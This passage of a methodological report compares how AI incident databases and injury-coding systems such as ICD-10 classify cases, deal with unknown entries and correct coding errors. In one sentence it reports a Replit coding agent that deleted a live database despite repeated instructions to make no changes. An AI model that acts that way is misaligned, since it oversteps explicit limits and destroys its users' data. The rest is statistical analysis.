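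Two of the MIT entries are unsettled, for different reasons. The entity entry is unsettled because the software produced the false translation but police officers made the arrest. A category for people who act on an AI system's output would fit this case better than "AI" or "human". *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has such a category, but its collection covers AI agents (systems that act through tools and permissions), so it would not include a translation error from 2017.

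The domain is unclear because the labels on the list describe different kinds of facts. "Malicious actors" describes who was responsible and what they intended, "misinformation" describes a kind of output, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is closer to a cause. The software's weakness in Arabic dialects could count as unequal performance across groups, a form of discrimination, or as a system failure. Like V13.4, a domain label combines several facts, but ICD-10's combinations are designed not to overlap. Sidhu and colleagues class the domain taxonomy as a taxonomy of harms. They also list as an open problem whether schemes designed for future risks can be adapted to past incidents.

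Kumar and colleagues' registry shows why separate axes are useful. Someone suffered actual harm in 184 of its 487 records, or 38%. Another axis records how each event came to light. Of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 caused harm, or 89%. Of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only five did. The overall 38% therefore mostly reflects how many of the records are disclosures and demonstrations. Readers can see this only because the registry records outcome and source separately.

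### Technology categories age

Sidhu and colleagues say that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They give this as an illustration rather than a measurement, but the Facebook case makes it easy to believe. Press reports at the time described Facebook's translator as combining convolutional and recurrent neural networks. A designer in 2017 could sensibly have made a category for each, and most of today's chatbot incidents would fit neither.

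A broader category such as "neural network" would have failed in the opposite way, because almost every recent incident involves one and the label no longer separates cases. Pittaras and McGregor tried to avoid both problems by choosing fairly general labels and letting annotators add new ones. Their list can grow as the technology changes, but incidents coded before a label was added won't have it. Unless someone recodes those incidents, the label's count will rise from zero even if the incidents it describes are no more common than before.

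Vehicle categories in injury coding have the same weakness. The US version of ICD-10, as published by Skyscape, lists riders of electric-assisted bicycles among motorcycle riders. If the courier buys an electric bicycle, her next crash on it will count as a motorcycle injury. If many people in a city made the same switch, recorded injuries could fall among cyclists and rise among motorcyclists without either group becoming safer or less safe.

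AI agents are creating a similar problem for older AI taxonomies. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes. A harm taxonomy from before such agents existed can classify the lost data, but probably not the tools and permissions that let the agent delete it. Kumar and colleagues found that the main AI incident databases don't consistently require fields for an agent's role, its tools, what triggered the event or whether a safeguard worked.

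Harm axes go out of date more slowly because people can lose their lives, money or liberty in the same ways whatever software is involved. If a large language model mistranslated someone's post tomorrow and police arrested them, the harm code would be the same as in 2017. The goal, translation, would also be the same, though goals are harder to code for a chatbot with no single purpose. Harm lists do need occasional additions, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Even so, harm is a safer main axis for tracking long-term trends, with the technical method as a secondary label.

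### Several taxonomies, none complete

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts several taxonomies rather than a single official one, on the grounds that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not largely duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and it should ideally map onto the other major taxonomies.

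Sidhu and colleagues defend this variety. They argue that definitions of an incident need to agree across jurisdictions because legal duties depend on them, but that taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. The Facebook case supports their argument, since a civil rights lawyer would look for the wrongful arrest, an engineer would look for the weak training data, and a single list would serve one of them badly.

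The drawback is incomplete coverage. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the AIID's taxonomies has been applied to the whole database, although the policy is to prefer ones that already cover all the applicable incidents. A researcher who wants to combine two taxonomies, for example to find out which technical failures lead to physical injury, can use only the incidents labeled under both. If the CSET and GMF coders had chosen their 214 and 188 incidents independently, only about 54 of the 750 or so incidents then in the AIID (750 × 214/750 × 188/750) would have had both sets of labels. The true overlap may be larger, since both groups may have started with the same well-known cases, but then it would also be less representative.

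The labour needed to close the gap looks modest. Pittaras and McGregor reported that annotators take 20 to 30 minutes per incident when they have to create new labels, but only three to five when the labels already exist. At the faster rate, one annotator could code the 1,460 incidents that the AIID held in mid-2026 in 73 to 122 hours. This estimate is optimistic because the annotators in the trial were specialists and CSET has two people code each incident. Even at 30 minutes per incident, the whole database would take 730 hours, or less than half a year of full-time work. Machine labelling, as in the MIT tracker, avoids most of this labour but still needs validation.

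The ICECI's structure suggests a way to keep several taxonomies without losing coverage. Its core axes apply to every injury, and coders use the transport or sports module only when relevant. AIID editors could code every incident on a few axes that are unlikely to become outdated quickly, such as whether harm occurred, what kind it was and whether a person acted on the system's output. Specialists could then add technical causes or details about agents to the incidents they study. The core would have to be short because news reports, like the hospital records in Kerman, often lack the facts needed to code more axes.

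## Coding cases that are unknown or fit no category

When a source leaves out a fact needed to code an axis, the coder still has to enter something. A specific value can be missing for several reasons, and whoever maintains the database needs to respond differently to each. Coding every such case as "unknown" would hide which reason applies.

Besides "other specified" and "unspecified", a coder needs "undetermined" and "not applicable". If a coroner investigates a drowning but can't establish whether the victim fell, jumped or was pushed, the intent is "undetermined", and the ICD-10 code is Y21. If a man falls off a ladder, the field for the victim's vehicle is "not applicable".

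| Entry | What the coder knows | What a growing share suggests | What the keeper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other specified | The facts, but no category fits them | The list is out of date | Read the cases and add categories |
| Unspecified | Too little to choose | Sources have become thinner, or coders more hurried | Ask the source, or find another record |
| Undetermined after inquiry | Somebody investigated and couldn't decide | Cases are harder, or investigators want stronger proof | Check whether the investigators' rules changed |
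| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | The mix of cases has changed | Leave these cases out of the percentages |

These readings are only first guesses, because tired coders may also choose "other specified" to avoid searching a long list. But nobody can make even these guesses if the keeper merges the four entries into one "unknown" row.

Harms that first fall under "Other" can later get their own category. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* kept an "Other" type because no version of the framework was likely to describe every harm in a data source. It named psychological harm as one that users might want to add. The MIT tracker's harm scale, which grew out of CSET's categories, now has a category for psychological harm.

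### X59, Y34 and V89

ICD-10's vague codes differ in how much they leave out. V89.2 records a motor-vehicle accident in traffic. X59, "exposure to unspecified factor", records that there was an accident but not what kind. Y34, "unspecified event, undetermined intent", does not specify whether the event was an accident.

Whether a code is too vague depends on what is being counted. V89.2, the ICD-10 code for a person injured in an unspecified motor-vehicle traffic accident, is specific enough for a count of road deaths but not for a count of pedestrian deaths. Mortality statisticians use the term "garbage code" for a code too vague to serve as a cause of death. *Mortality from Unspecified Unintentional Injury among Individuals Aged 65 Years and Older* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports that some researchers consider data poor when more than about 10% of deaths have such codes, while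 others set the limit at 20%.

### Norway's missing falls

Norway exceeded both limits. *Injury death certificates without specification of the circumstances* (Ellingsen, Ebbing and colleagues, 2018) covers all 24,963 injury deaths among Norwegian residents from 2005 to 2014. Coders had assigned X59 to 6,440 of these deaths (25.8%) and Y34 to two.

The typical person whose death was coded X59 was a woman in her late eighties who broke her hip and died in a nursing home. She might have died of pneumonia or heart failure weeks after the injury, and the doctor who signed the death certificate might never have learned how she broke her hip. Many doctors didn't consider a hip fracture an accident.

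A change in coding rules also moved deaths into X59. From 1996 to 2004, Norwegian coders treated a broken thigh bone with no stated cause as an "unspecified fall", W19. Norway dropped that rule in 2005, and such deaths were then coded as X59. Recorded fall deaths would have dropped that year even if old people were falling as often as before.

To estimate how the 6,440 people had been hurt, the researchers used the 18,523 injury deaths with a known cause. They sorted these into six groups: road accidents, falls, accidental poisonings, suicides, homicides, and a mixed group of other accidents and events of undetermined intent. V89 deaths went into the road group, so they counted as known here. The researchers then fitted a multinomial logistic regression to a random two thirds of the deaths. This model estimates the probability of each cause from the main injury, the place of death, age, sex,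 the type of autopsy (if any), whether the scene of the injury was recorded, and whether the death came before 2010.

For each death, the model adds up weights for these facts to get a score for each cause. A hip fracture, for example, adds a lot to the score for a fall. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a cause = exp(score of that cause) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all six causes

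If a death scores 3 for a fall and 0 for each of the other five causes, the probability of a fall is e³ ÷ (e³ + 5), or about 80%. The researchers assigned each death to its most probable cause.

They tested the model on the remaining third of the deaths, where they could check the answers. It assigned 71% of them to the right group. It identified 85% of the falls and misclassified only 4% of the other deaths as falls. The main injury mattered most, and without it accuracy dropped to 49%. The researchers repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new random splits, and the results hardly changed.

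The model classified 97% of the X59 deaths as falls. Adding these deaths raised the count of fatal falls over the decade from 4,218 to 10,490, and the age-adjusted yearly rate from 10.3 to 25.9 per 100,000 people.

### Do unknown cases resemble known ones?

The test on the remaining third covers only deaths with a known cause, so it doesn't measure how well the model did on X59 deaths. The injuries in the two groups were very different, with 79% of X59 deaths involving the hip or thigh, compared with 8% of deaths with a known cause.

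The model can account for that difference because it compares people with the same injury, age, place of death and so on. It assumes only that, among such people, those whose certificates leave out the cause died of the same mix of causes as those whose certificates include it. This could easily be false. For example, a doctor who suspects that an old man threw himself down the stairs, but isn't sure, may prefer to write nothing about the circumstances.

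The Norwegian registry could check its X59 deaths because it had begun asking the doctors about them. Of the 591 X59 deaths in 2015, it sent letters about 559 and received 379 replies, of which 291 contained enough information to assign a better cause.

| Cause | Model's estimate, 2005–2014 | Informative replies, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental fall | 97.4% | 88.3% (257) |
| Suicide | 1.7% | 5.2% (15) |
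| Road accident | 0.4% | 0.3% (1) |
| Other accident or undetermined intent | 0.4% | 1.0% (3) |
| Accidental poisoning or homicide | 0.1% | 0 |
| Disease, with the injury only contributing | Not an option | 5.2% (15) |

Ellingsen and colleagues regard the replies as strong support for the model, and the replies do support it strongly for falls. If 88% of the decade's X59 deaths were falls, the corrected total would be about 9,900 rather than 10,490, which is still more than twice the official figure.

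The model did worse on the rarer causes. If the replies are typical, the decade's X59 deaths included about 330 suicides, three times the model's estimate of 108. The gap may come partly from doctors' reluctance to record a suspected suicide, and partly from the rule of assigning each death to its most probable cause. If 100 deaths each have an 80% chance of being a fall, that rule produces 100 falls when about 80 would be right. Among Norwegian deaths with a known cause and a hip or thigh injury, about 96% were falls. The model classified 5,102 of the 5,103 X59 deaths with such an injury as falls, but at a rate of 96%, about 200 of them would have had other causes.

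The registry found a better cause for 298 of the 591 X59 deaths in 2015, including seven it resolved without a reply. Of those 298 deaths, 259 were falls. The other 293 deaths remained unexplained, so the share of falls was between 44%, if none of those people fell, and 93%, if all of them did. The model's estimate of 97% is therefore too high for 2015, mainly because the model could not identify disease as the real cause.

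The results also depend heavily on age. Of the 64 people under 50 with an X59 death, the model classed about 37 as suicides and eight as falls. Recoding every X59 death as a fall would therefore be roughly right for old people but wrong for most of those under 50.

When the doctor doesn't know either, another record may contain the missing information. Ellingsen and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Johansson and Westerling, which found that adding information from hospital stays in the last year of life would have raised the count of fatal falls for 1995 by 57%.

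### Redistribution in the Global Burden of Disease study

Reassigning vaguely coded cases with a statistical model is called redistribution. Its largest user is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates deaths by cause around the world and can't write to every doctor. Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Public health utility of cause of death data*, describe how its researchers sort garbage codes into four classes, by how far each code narrows down the cause:

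| Class | What the code leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost everything: infection, chronic disease or injury | Sepsis |
| 2 | The cause within one of those three broad groups | Unspecified unintentional injury |
| 3 | The cause within a narrower group | Cancer of an ill-defined site |
| 4 | The subtype of a single cause | Unspecified stroke |

X59 and Y34 account for 8.1% of the injury deaths that countries register under ICD-10. To redistribute them, the researchers use certificates that list every condition the doctor wrote down. They first work out which combinations of injuries appear on the X59 certificates. For each combination, they then look at certificates that do give a cause and see what the causes were. The share of X59 deaths that goes to a cause is

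sum over all combinations of (share of X59 deaths with that combination × share of known deaths with that combination that had the cause)

Suppose 70% of X59 deaths involve a hip fracture and 30% a head injury. Among deaths with a known cause, falls account for 95% of the hip fractures and 40% of the head injuries. The method assigns 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40, or 78.5%, of the X59 deaths to falls. Unlike the Norwegian model, it splits deaths between causes, so less likely causes still receive their share of deaths. It still depends on the assumption that unknown cases resemble known cases with the same injuries.

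Most countries don't supply such detailed certificates. The researchers fit another model to the places that do, then use it with death estimates from the previous round of the study to calculate shares for everywhere else. The effects can be large. In France, the count of fatal falls for 2015 rose from 7,590 to 18,247 after redistribution and some other corrections.

Using the previous round's estimates makes the method partly circular, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. If one round assigns too many deaths to a cause, the next round will assign too many vaguely coded deaths to it as well.

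For some other codes, the GBD uses a cruder method and divides garbage-coded deaths in proportion to the known ones. It redistributes about 40% of all its garbage-coded deaths this way. The method is accurate only if deaths from every possible cause are equally likely to be given the vague code, which was not true in Norway. Falls made up 23% of Norwegian injury deaths with a known cause and suicides 29%, so dividing the X59 deaths in those proportions would have produced about 1,470 falls and 1,880 suicides. The GBD reduces the error by doing the calculation separately for each age group, but even among Norwegians aged 70 and over, only 60% of injury deaths with a known cause were falls.

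Outside critics have concentrated on road deaths, where police figures offer an independent check. In 2015, Bhalla and Harrison, in *GBD-2010 overestimates deaths from road injuries in OECD countries*, compared the study's 2010 estimates with government statistics from 25 mostly rich countries and concluded that the estimates were too high. Ellingsen's team likewise found little sign of hidden road deaths, since their model reassigned only 0.4% of X59 deaths to road injuries. The GBD has revised its methods since 2010, so the criticism doesn't establish how good they are now, but it does show that redistributed figures need checking against a source that wasn't used to produce them.

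### How better coding produces a false rise

Vague codes do the most damage to trends, because the share of cases that receive them seldom stays the same. Suppose 100 old people in a town die from falls every year. If doctors describe the fall on 60 death certificates in the first year and on 90 after a training course, recorded fall deaths rise by half even though the actual number hasn't changed.

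| | First year | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fatal falls | 100 | 100 |
| Coded as falls | 60 | 90 |
| Coded as unspecified | 40 | 10 |
| Possible number of falls | 60–100 | 90–100 |

Recorded fall deaths rise by 50%, although no more people die from falls. In the last row, the lower figure of each range is the number of fall deaths if none of the unspecified deaths were falls, and the upper figure is the number if all of them were. The two ranges overlap, so the records are compatible with no change in fall deaths.

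Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in American states when they studied accidental injury deaths among people aged 65 and over from 1999 to 2013. Of the 36 states with enough deaths to analyse, 29 significantly reduced the share of these deaths with an unspecified cause. In Massachusetts it fell from 36% to 11%. In all 29 states, the recorded rate of fatal falls tended to be higher in years when the unspecified rate was lower.

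Comparing trends in fatal falls between Minnesota and neighbouring Wisconsin would be a mistake. Minnesota's rate of unspecified deaths dropped from 36.8 to 8.4 per 100,000 older people. If those deaths had mostly been falls, better death certificates alone could have added up to 28 per 100,000 to its recorded fall rate. Wisconsin's rate of unspecified deaths started at 4.1 and ended at 5.4, so it had few such deaths to reclassify.

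The correlations can't show how many deaths moved from unspecified to specific codes. Any cause of death that rises steadily for 15 years will correlate with any code that declines steadily over the same period. In Illinois, traffic deaths fell along with unspecified deaths, with a correlation of 0.86, though better coding is unlikely to have removed crash deaths from the records. Hu and Mamady made a better estimate using national data from 1999 to 2010. According to Ellingsen and colleagues, Hu and Mamady found that fatal falls among older Americans rose by 77% on the raw figures and by 61% after adjustment for more specific reporting. So more specific reporting accounted for about a fifth of the apparent rise.

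The problem persists. Bairami, Hajizadeh and Kiadaliri (2025), in *Contributions of injury deaths to changes in life expectancy and disparity*, found that X59 was the leading cause code among unintentional injury deaths in their G7 data. They warned that any change in miscoding between their two periods, 2001–03 and 2017–19, would bias their estimates for individual causes.

### "Maybe", "unclear" and blank

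Coders of AI incidents have residual entries too, but one word can stand for several situations. The field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page show how CSET's coders handled missing facts:

| Question | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system deployed or sold to users? | Maybe | The information is missing, or the use is unclear |
| Was the system AI? | Maybe | The coder can't tell AI from simpler automation |
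| Did it treat a protected group differently? | Unsure | Accounts conflict |
| Which technical methods did it use? | Unclear | The coder lacks the information |
| Were operating conditions abnormal? | Blank | Nothing was abnormal, or no source mentioned it |

Coders often answer "maybe" to the second question because the definition of AI is vague. A better definition could fix that, but it wouldn't help with the first question, where "maybe" usually means the news report had too little detail. CSET asked coders to add a note when they left the level of harm unclear or blank. Readers can find the reason for an individual incident in these notes, but can't count the reasons across incidents.

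Some questions have far more missing information than others. In the later CSET charts, only one of 268 sector labels is "unclear", since almost any news story makes clear whether it is about a hospital or a shop. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which covers an earlier set of 100 incidents, lists intent as unclear in 24 and the type of technical failure as unknown in 22. Both exceed the looser 20% limit for mortality data. A single quality score for the whole database would hide this difference.

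Better coders wouldn't do much about the technical gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. Developers and deployers hold most of that material. An AIID editor could write to them, as the Norwegian registry wrote to doctors, and record whether they answered. Court papers are another source, as with the Zürich knife attack. But someone then has to update the label, and CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024.

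"Undetermined after inquiry" should be rare in these databases, because the editors don't investigate. It would fit a case in which a court or regulator examined the evidence and couldn't decide. Keeping it separate from "unspecified" would help researchers see which cases are still worth following up.

### When silence counts as no harm

The MIT tracker's severity scale has a more serious version of the problem. The scale rates each incident for 13 types of harm on five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page, "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The same rating can therefore mean that an incident caused slight distress, that it caused none, or that the reporter never asked about distress.

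With about 1,600 incidents and 13 types of harm, the tracker contains roughly 20,800 ratings. Most news stories describe one or two types of harm. If the average were two, at least 17,600 ratings would be "Negligible" only because the story didn't describe that type of harm.

Suppose that each year 30 out of 100 chatbot incidents leave a user seriously distressed. In the first year, journalists mention the distress in ten stories, and the tracker rates the other 90 incidents "Negligible" for psychological harm. The next year, journalists have learned to ask about distress and mention it in 20 stories, so serious psychological harm appears to have doubled. As with the false rise in falls, only the reporting has changed, but here there is no shrinking "unspecified" row to show it. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the four basic problems with raw incident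 counts.

CSET's earlier scale did better because it kept negligible and unknown cases separate. Of the 100 incidents, 46 fell under "Negligible", meaning a minor and easily remedied inconvenience or expense, and 16 under "Unclear/unknown". Merging the two categories would have made 62 incidents look trivial.

Coding an unmentioned harm as "none" is reasonable if reporters almost never leave out that kind of harm. The same early labels marked "lives lost" as false when there was no evidence of a death, and a journalist who knew of a death would surely mention it. Reporters can easily leave out distress, lost privacy or a small financial loss, so for these harms the scale needs separate entries for "none", "negligible" and "not stated".

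Requiring a supporting quotation for every code would keep "none" and "not stated" apart. A coder could enter "none" only when a source indicates that nobody suffered that harm, and would enter "not stated" when there is nothing to quote. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had a language model label 9,001 AI incidents and required a quotation for every label. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar practice in the GMF taxonomy, whose annotators save passages from the reports along with their reasons.

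### What to publish with each table

The early CSET labels on intent show why it would be premature to redistribute unclear AI cases the way the GBD redistributes garbage codes.

| Intent | Incidents | If every unclear case belonged here |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 72 | 96 |
| Deliberate or expected | 4 | 28 |
| Unclear | 24 | – |

A model that gave each case to its most probable group would probably call nearly all 24 accidents, because it would have only four deliberate cases to learn from. But companies and criminals have good reason to hide intent, so deliberate cases may well be more common among the unclear ones. Nothing in these records plays the part of the hip fracture, a fact that is nearly always known and points strongly to the answer. The true number of deliberate cases could be anything from four to 28, and for now the range is the honest result. (Some injury systems avoid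 the question by coding unknown intent as "accident", which hides the doubt altogether.)

Each published table should therefore keep separate residual rows for "other specified", "unspecified", "undetermined" and "not applicable", and give a range like the one above for every category that matters. A table covering several years needs these rows for each year so that readers can see whether a category grew while "unspecified" shrank. The maintainer should also state the coding rules in force and the date of the last update, since a change like Norway's in 2005 can move thousands of cases.

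Redistributed figures should go in a separate column beside the original counts. The notes to that column should name the cases used to train the model and give the result of checking a sample of the unknown cases. If the keeper asked sources for more information, the table should show how many were asked, how many answered and how many answers helped. Only the Norwegian registry's figures on its letters made it possible to work out that the 97% was too high.

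When a default value is unavoidable, the keeper can measure how much it affects the results. Allmendinger's team needed a date for each incident to compare it with what companies had disclosed to investors beforehand. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents they compared, no source reported when the harm began, so they used the date in the database. They published how many dates were missing and reran the analysis with database dates for every incident. The share of incidents whose type of risk the companies had never disclosed fell from 50% to 47%, so the missing dates made little difference.

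## Measuring and correcting coding errors

Wrong codes are harder to detect than residual codes, which at least show that a fact is missing. An assault that a hospital has coded as an accident looks exactly like a real accident in the data. Someone has to return to the original records and code them again more carefully to find out how often this happens. This produces a misclassification matrix, a table that compares the true category of each case with the category on file.

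### Gunshot wounds at three hospitals

*Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (Miller, Azrael and colleagues, 2022) presents such a table for 1,227 patients with gunshot wounds who arrived at three trauma centres in Boston and Seattle between October 2015 and December 2019. Researchers read each medical record and used a detailed manual to decide whether the shooting was an accident, an assault, self-harm or a legal intervention (a shooting by police). If they couldn't tell, they entered "undetermined". They then compared their answers with the codes the hospitals' own coders had chosen from ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10.

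| True intent, from the full record | Coded accident | Coded assault | Coded self-harm | Coded legal intervention | Coded undetermined | Conflicting codes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 148 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 168 |
| Assault | 234 | 555 | 0 | 2 | 40 | 6 | 837 |
| Self-harm | 9 | 0 | 111 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 124 |
| Legal intervention | 9 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 43 |
| Undetermined | 32 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 55 |
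| Total | 432 | 581 | 119 | 32 | 55 | 8 | 1,227 |

Sensitivity comes from reading along a row, and positive predictive value from reading down a column:

sensitivity for assault = 555 ÷ 837 = 66.3%

positive predictive value of the accident code = 148 ÷ 432 = 34.3%

The largest error was recording 234 assaults, 28.0% of the total, as accidents. Very few errors went the other way, so the hospital data contained 432 accidents when there were really 168. A third of assaults didn't receive the assault code, but 95.5% of the cases that did were assaults.

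These errors also distort the data on who gets hurt in accidents. Black patients accounted for 32% of the injuries coded as accidents but only 14% of the actual accidents. Anyone who used the hospital codes to plan a gun-safety campaign would have overestimated the share of accident victims who were Black.

At least two of the researchers coded 111 of the cases, and they disagreed about six (5.4%). They settled each disagreement as a team. If the manual had been ambiguous, they corrected it and rechecked the cases that the ambiguity might have affected. The study's three urban trauma centres can't represent the whole country, but national figures show the same pattern. In 2016, half of the firearm injuries in a national sample of emergency visits had accident codes, while better sources put the share of accidents below 20%.

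### Why the coder's job matters

The three hospitals also employ trauma registrars, who record injury details for a separate registry. Registrars correctly coded 709 of 740 assaults, a sensitivity of about 96%, and 93% of the cases they coded as accidents really were accidents. The two groups of patients differed slightly because one hospital's registry left out people who went home after emergency treatment, but that can't explain a 30-percentage-point gap in sensitivity.

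Registrars deal only with injuries, and their job includes finding out how each one happened. Hospitals hire medical records coders mainly for billing. These coders also enter an external cause code, but the hospital can't bill for it, so they have little reason to search a long record for the circumstances of a shooting.

The record often contained the facts needed to code an assault correctly. In 439 of the assaults, it explicitly described violence or called the shooter something like an "assailant". Billing coders still recorded 97 of these (22%) as accidents, and they did the same with about a fifth of the shootings that the record clearly described as drive-bys. Miller and colleagues had no data on individual coders, so they couldn't tell whether a few people made most of the mistakes. Retraining would help if they did, but regular checks by supervisors would probably do more if everyone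 makes occasional mistakes.

### What coders enter when nobody describes the intent

Part of the problem is the default intent that coders must enter when the record doesn't give one. It was "undetermined" under ICD-9-CM, which American hospitals used until September 2015, and is "accident" under ICD-10-CM.

Suppose a man with several bullet wounds tells a doctor that he was walking down the street, heard shots and realised he was bleeding. The researchers would class this as an assault based on the circumstances. A billing coder who follows the ICD-10-CM rule will code it as an accident because nobody recorded that the shooting was intentional. The researchers identified 398 assaults from circumstances alone, and billing coders had recorded 35% of those as accidents.

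The default can't explain the 22% error rate for explicitly described assaults. Coding errors also predate ICD-10-CM, although the switch to it did cause a jump in recorded trends. Under ICD-9-CM, the two Boston hospitals' codes correctly identified 77.0% of assaults, and only 38.0% of the cases coded as accidents were actually accidents.

In April 2024, an ICD committee was considering changing the default for firearm injuries to "assault" or "undetermined". Miller's team favoured "assault" because it is most likely to be correct. But assaults made up 68% of the shootings in Miller's hospitals and only 51% of those attended by ambulance crews across North Carolina. Snyder, Ising and Waller (2024), in *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, warned that defaulting to "assault" would replace one error with another. They also feared that inflated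 assault figures would add to the stigma on communities that already suffer most from gun violence.

"Undetermined" is the safer default because coders don't have to invent an answer, and readers can see how many cases it contains. Adding a separate "unspecified" code would be better still, because 36 of the 55 cases that Miller's researchers couldn't resolve lacked information, and only 19 had credible but conflicting evidence.

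AI incident databases have default rules too. CSET's "maybe" works much like "undetermined", and CSET forbids annotators to record discrimination just because they would expect it. The MIT tracker's "Negligible" rating for unreported harms is closer to the ICD-10-CM default.

### How steady errors create a false trend

A coding error can distort a trend even if coders make it at the same rate every year. Suppose a city has 100 gun accidents and 500 gun assaults in one year, and its coders make the same errors as those in Miller's study. They record 88.1% of accidents and 28.0% of assaults as accidents:

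0.881 × 100 + 0.280 × 500 = 228 coded accidents

The next year, assaults rise to 700 and accidents stay at 100.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accidents | 100 | 100 | None |
| True assaults | 500 | 700 | +40% |
| Coded accidents | 228 | 284 | +25% |
| Coded assaults | 336 | 469 | +39% |

All 56 extra "accidents" are miscoded assaults, which make the city appear to have a growing problem with gun accidents. The assault figures are about a third too low in both years, but their trend is almost right. Small categories are most at risk of distortion when cases from a much larger category are miscoded into them.

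Multiplying the number of coded accidents by the code's positive predictive value removes the false rise only if someone measures that value again each year. The value falls from 39% in the first year to 31% in the second because a larger share of the coded accidents are assaults. An analyst who used 39% for both years would still report a 25% rise.

### Correcting the counts

The rows of the matrix are more useful for this correction, because they give the share of each true category that coders put under each code. With two categories, the coded totals are:

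coded accidents = 0.881 × accidents + 0.280 × assaults

coded assaults = 0.048 × accidents + 0.663 × assaults

The analyst knows the coded totals and the four rates, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The solution is:

accidents = (0.663 × coded accidents − 0.280 × coded assaults) ÷ 0.571

assaults = (0.881 × coded assaults − 0.048 × coded accidents) ÷ 0.571

The divisor, 0.571, is 0.881 × 0.663 − 0.280 × 0.048. Applied to the second year's 284 coded accidents and 469 coded assaults, the formula recovers the true totals of 100 accidents and 700 assaults. For more categories, let M be the matrix with each row written as shares, c the list of coded totals and t the list of true totals. Then c = Mᵀt, and the correction is t = (Mᵀ)⁻¹c.

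### When the correction fails

The city's corrected figures were exactly right because the example used the same rates to create the errors and to remove them. A real analyst has only estimates of those rates. Miller's 28.0% comes from 837 assaults, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 31%. If the true rate were 25%, with correspondingly more assaults coded as assaults, the corrected number of accidents in the second year would be 133, and if it were 31%, the number would be 63. The corrected number of assaults would vary much less in proportion, from 668 to 736.

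With a smaller sample, the correction can give impossible results. If an audit of 50 assaults found a 28% error rate, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 12 points. A rate of 36% is well within that margin, and at that rate the formula gives a negative number of accidents. Statistical models can rule out impossible answers and give a range, but they can't make up for the imprecision of a small sample.

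Error rates also differ between places. Snyder and colleagues linked 3,401 ambulance records from 2021 and 2022 to emergency department visits and compared the hospital codes with their own reading of the ambulance crews' notes. The hospital codes had a sensitivity of 18.2% for assault, compared with 66.3% in Miller's study. The next table applies Miller's rates to North Carolina. The reviewers' totals are estimates based on the percentages Snyder and colleagues published.

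| North Carolina | Accidents | Assaults |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital codes | 1,987 | 462 |
| Hospital codes corrected with Miller's rates | about 2,080 | about 550 |
| Reviewers' reading of ambulance records | about 510 | about 1,930 |

The correction moves the number of accidents further from the reviewers' figure. One reason is that a quarter of the North Carolina visits had no firearm cause code, whereas Miller's team selected only patients who had one. The two studies also checked the hospital codes against different kinds of records. A matrix is reliable only for similar cases coded by similar people under the same rules, so even the same hospitals need a new one when the rules change.

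### Agreement between coders of AI incidents

Most checks on AI incident labels compare one coder's labels with another's rather than with a fuller record of the incident. At CSET, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and staff checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database still warns readers to expect mistakes. Paeth and colleagues attribute some of the remaining disagreement to annotators' different cultural and personal backgrounds, but they don't quantify it.

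Other researchers have published figures. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor, and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) covers which work tasks AI affected in each incident. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers technical failures in services that run AI models. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted AI failures into six classes and asked an outside engineer to label some of them.

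Most of these studies used Cohen's kappa. Jiao's team also used Krippendorff's alpha. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels.

| Study | What people coded | Incidents compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 | alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure | 150 | alpha 0.67 |
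| Jiao and colleagues | Whether a worst case was plausible | 150 | kappa 0.58 |
| *The Quiet Path* | Work tasks affected by AI | 100 | kappa 0.89 |
| *Enhancing reliability* | Root cause, in four categories | 31 | kappa 0.89 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure, in six categories | 20 | kappa 1.00 |

By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about types of failure as provisional. Their coders had particular trouble separating "contextual norms violation" (AI use that breaks the expectations of a setting, such as a school) from failure to comply with regulations. Contextual norms violation was the most common failure in the collection, with 398 incidents, but its lead may partly reflect how coders separated the two categories.

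The two studies with the fewest incidents don't justify much confidence in their results. The 95% interval for the 31 technical incidents runs from 0.75 to 1.00. Bajaj and the engineer agreed on all 20 incidents, but coders who disagree on 14% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about one time in 20.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

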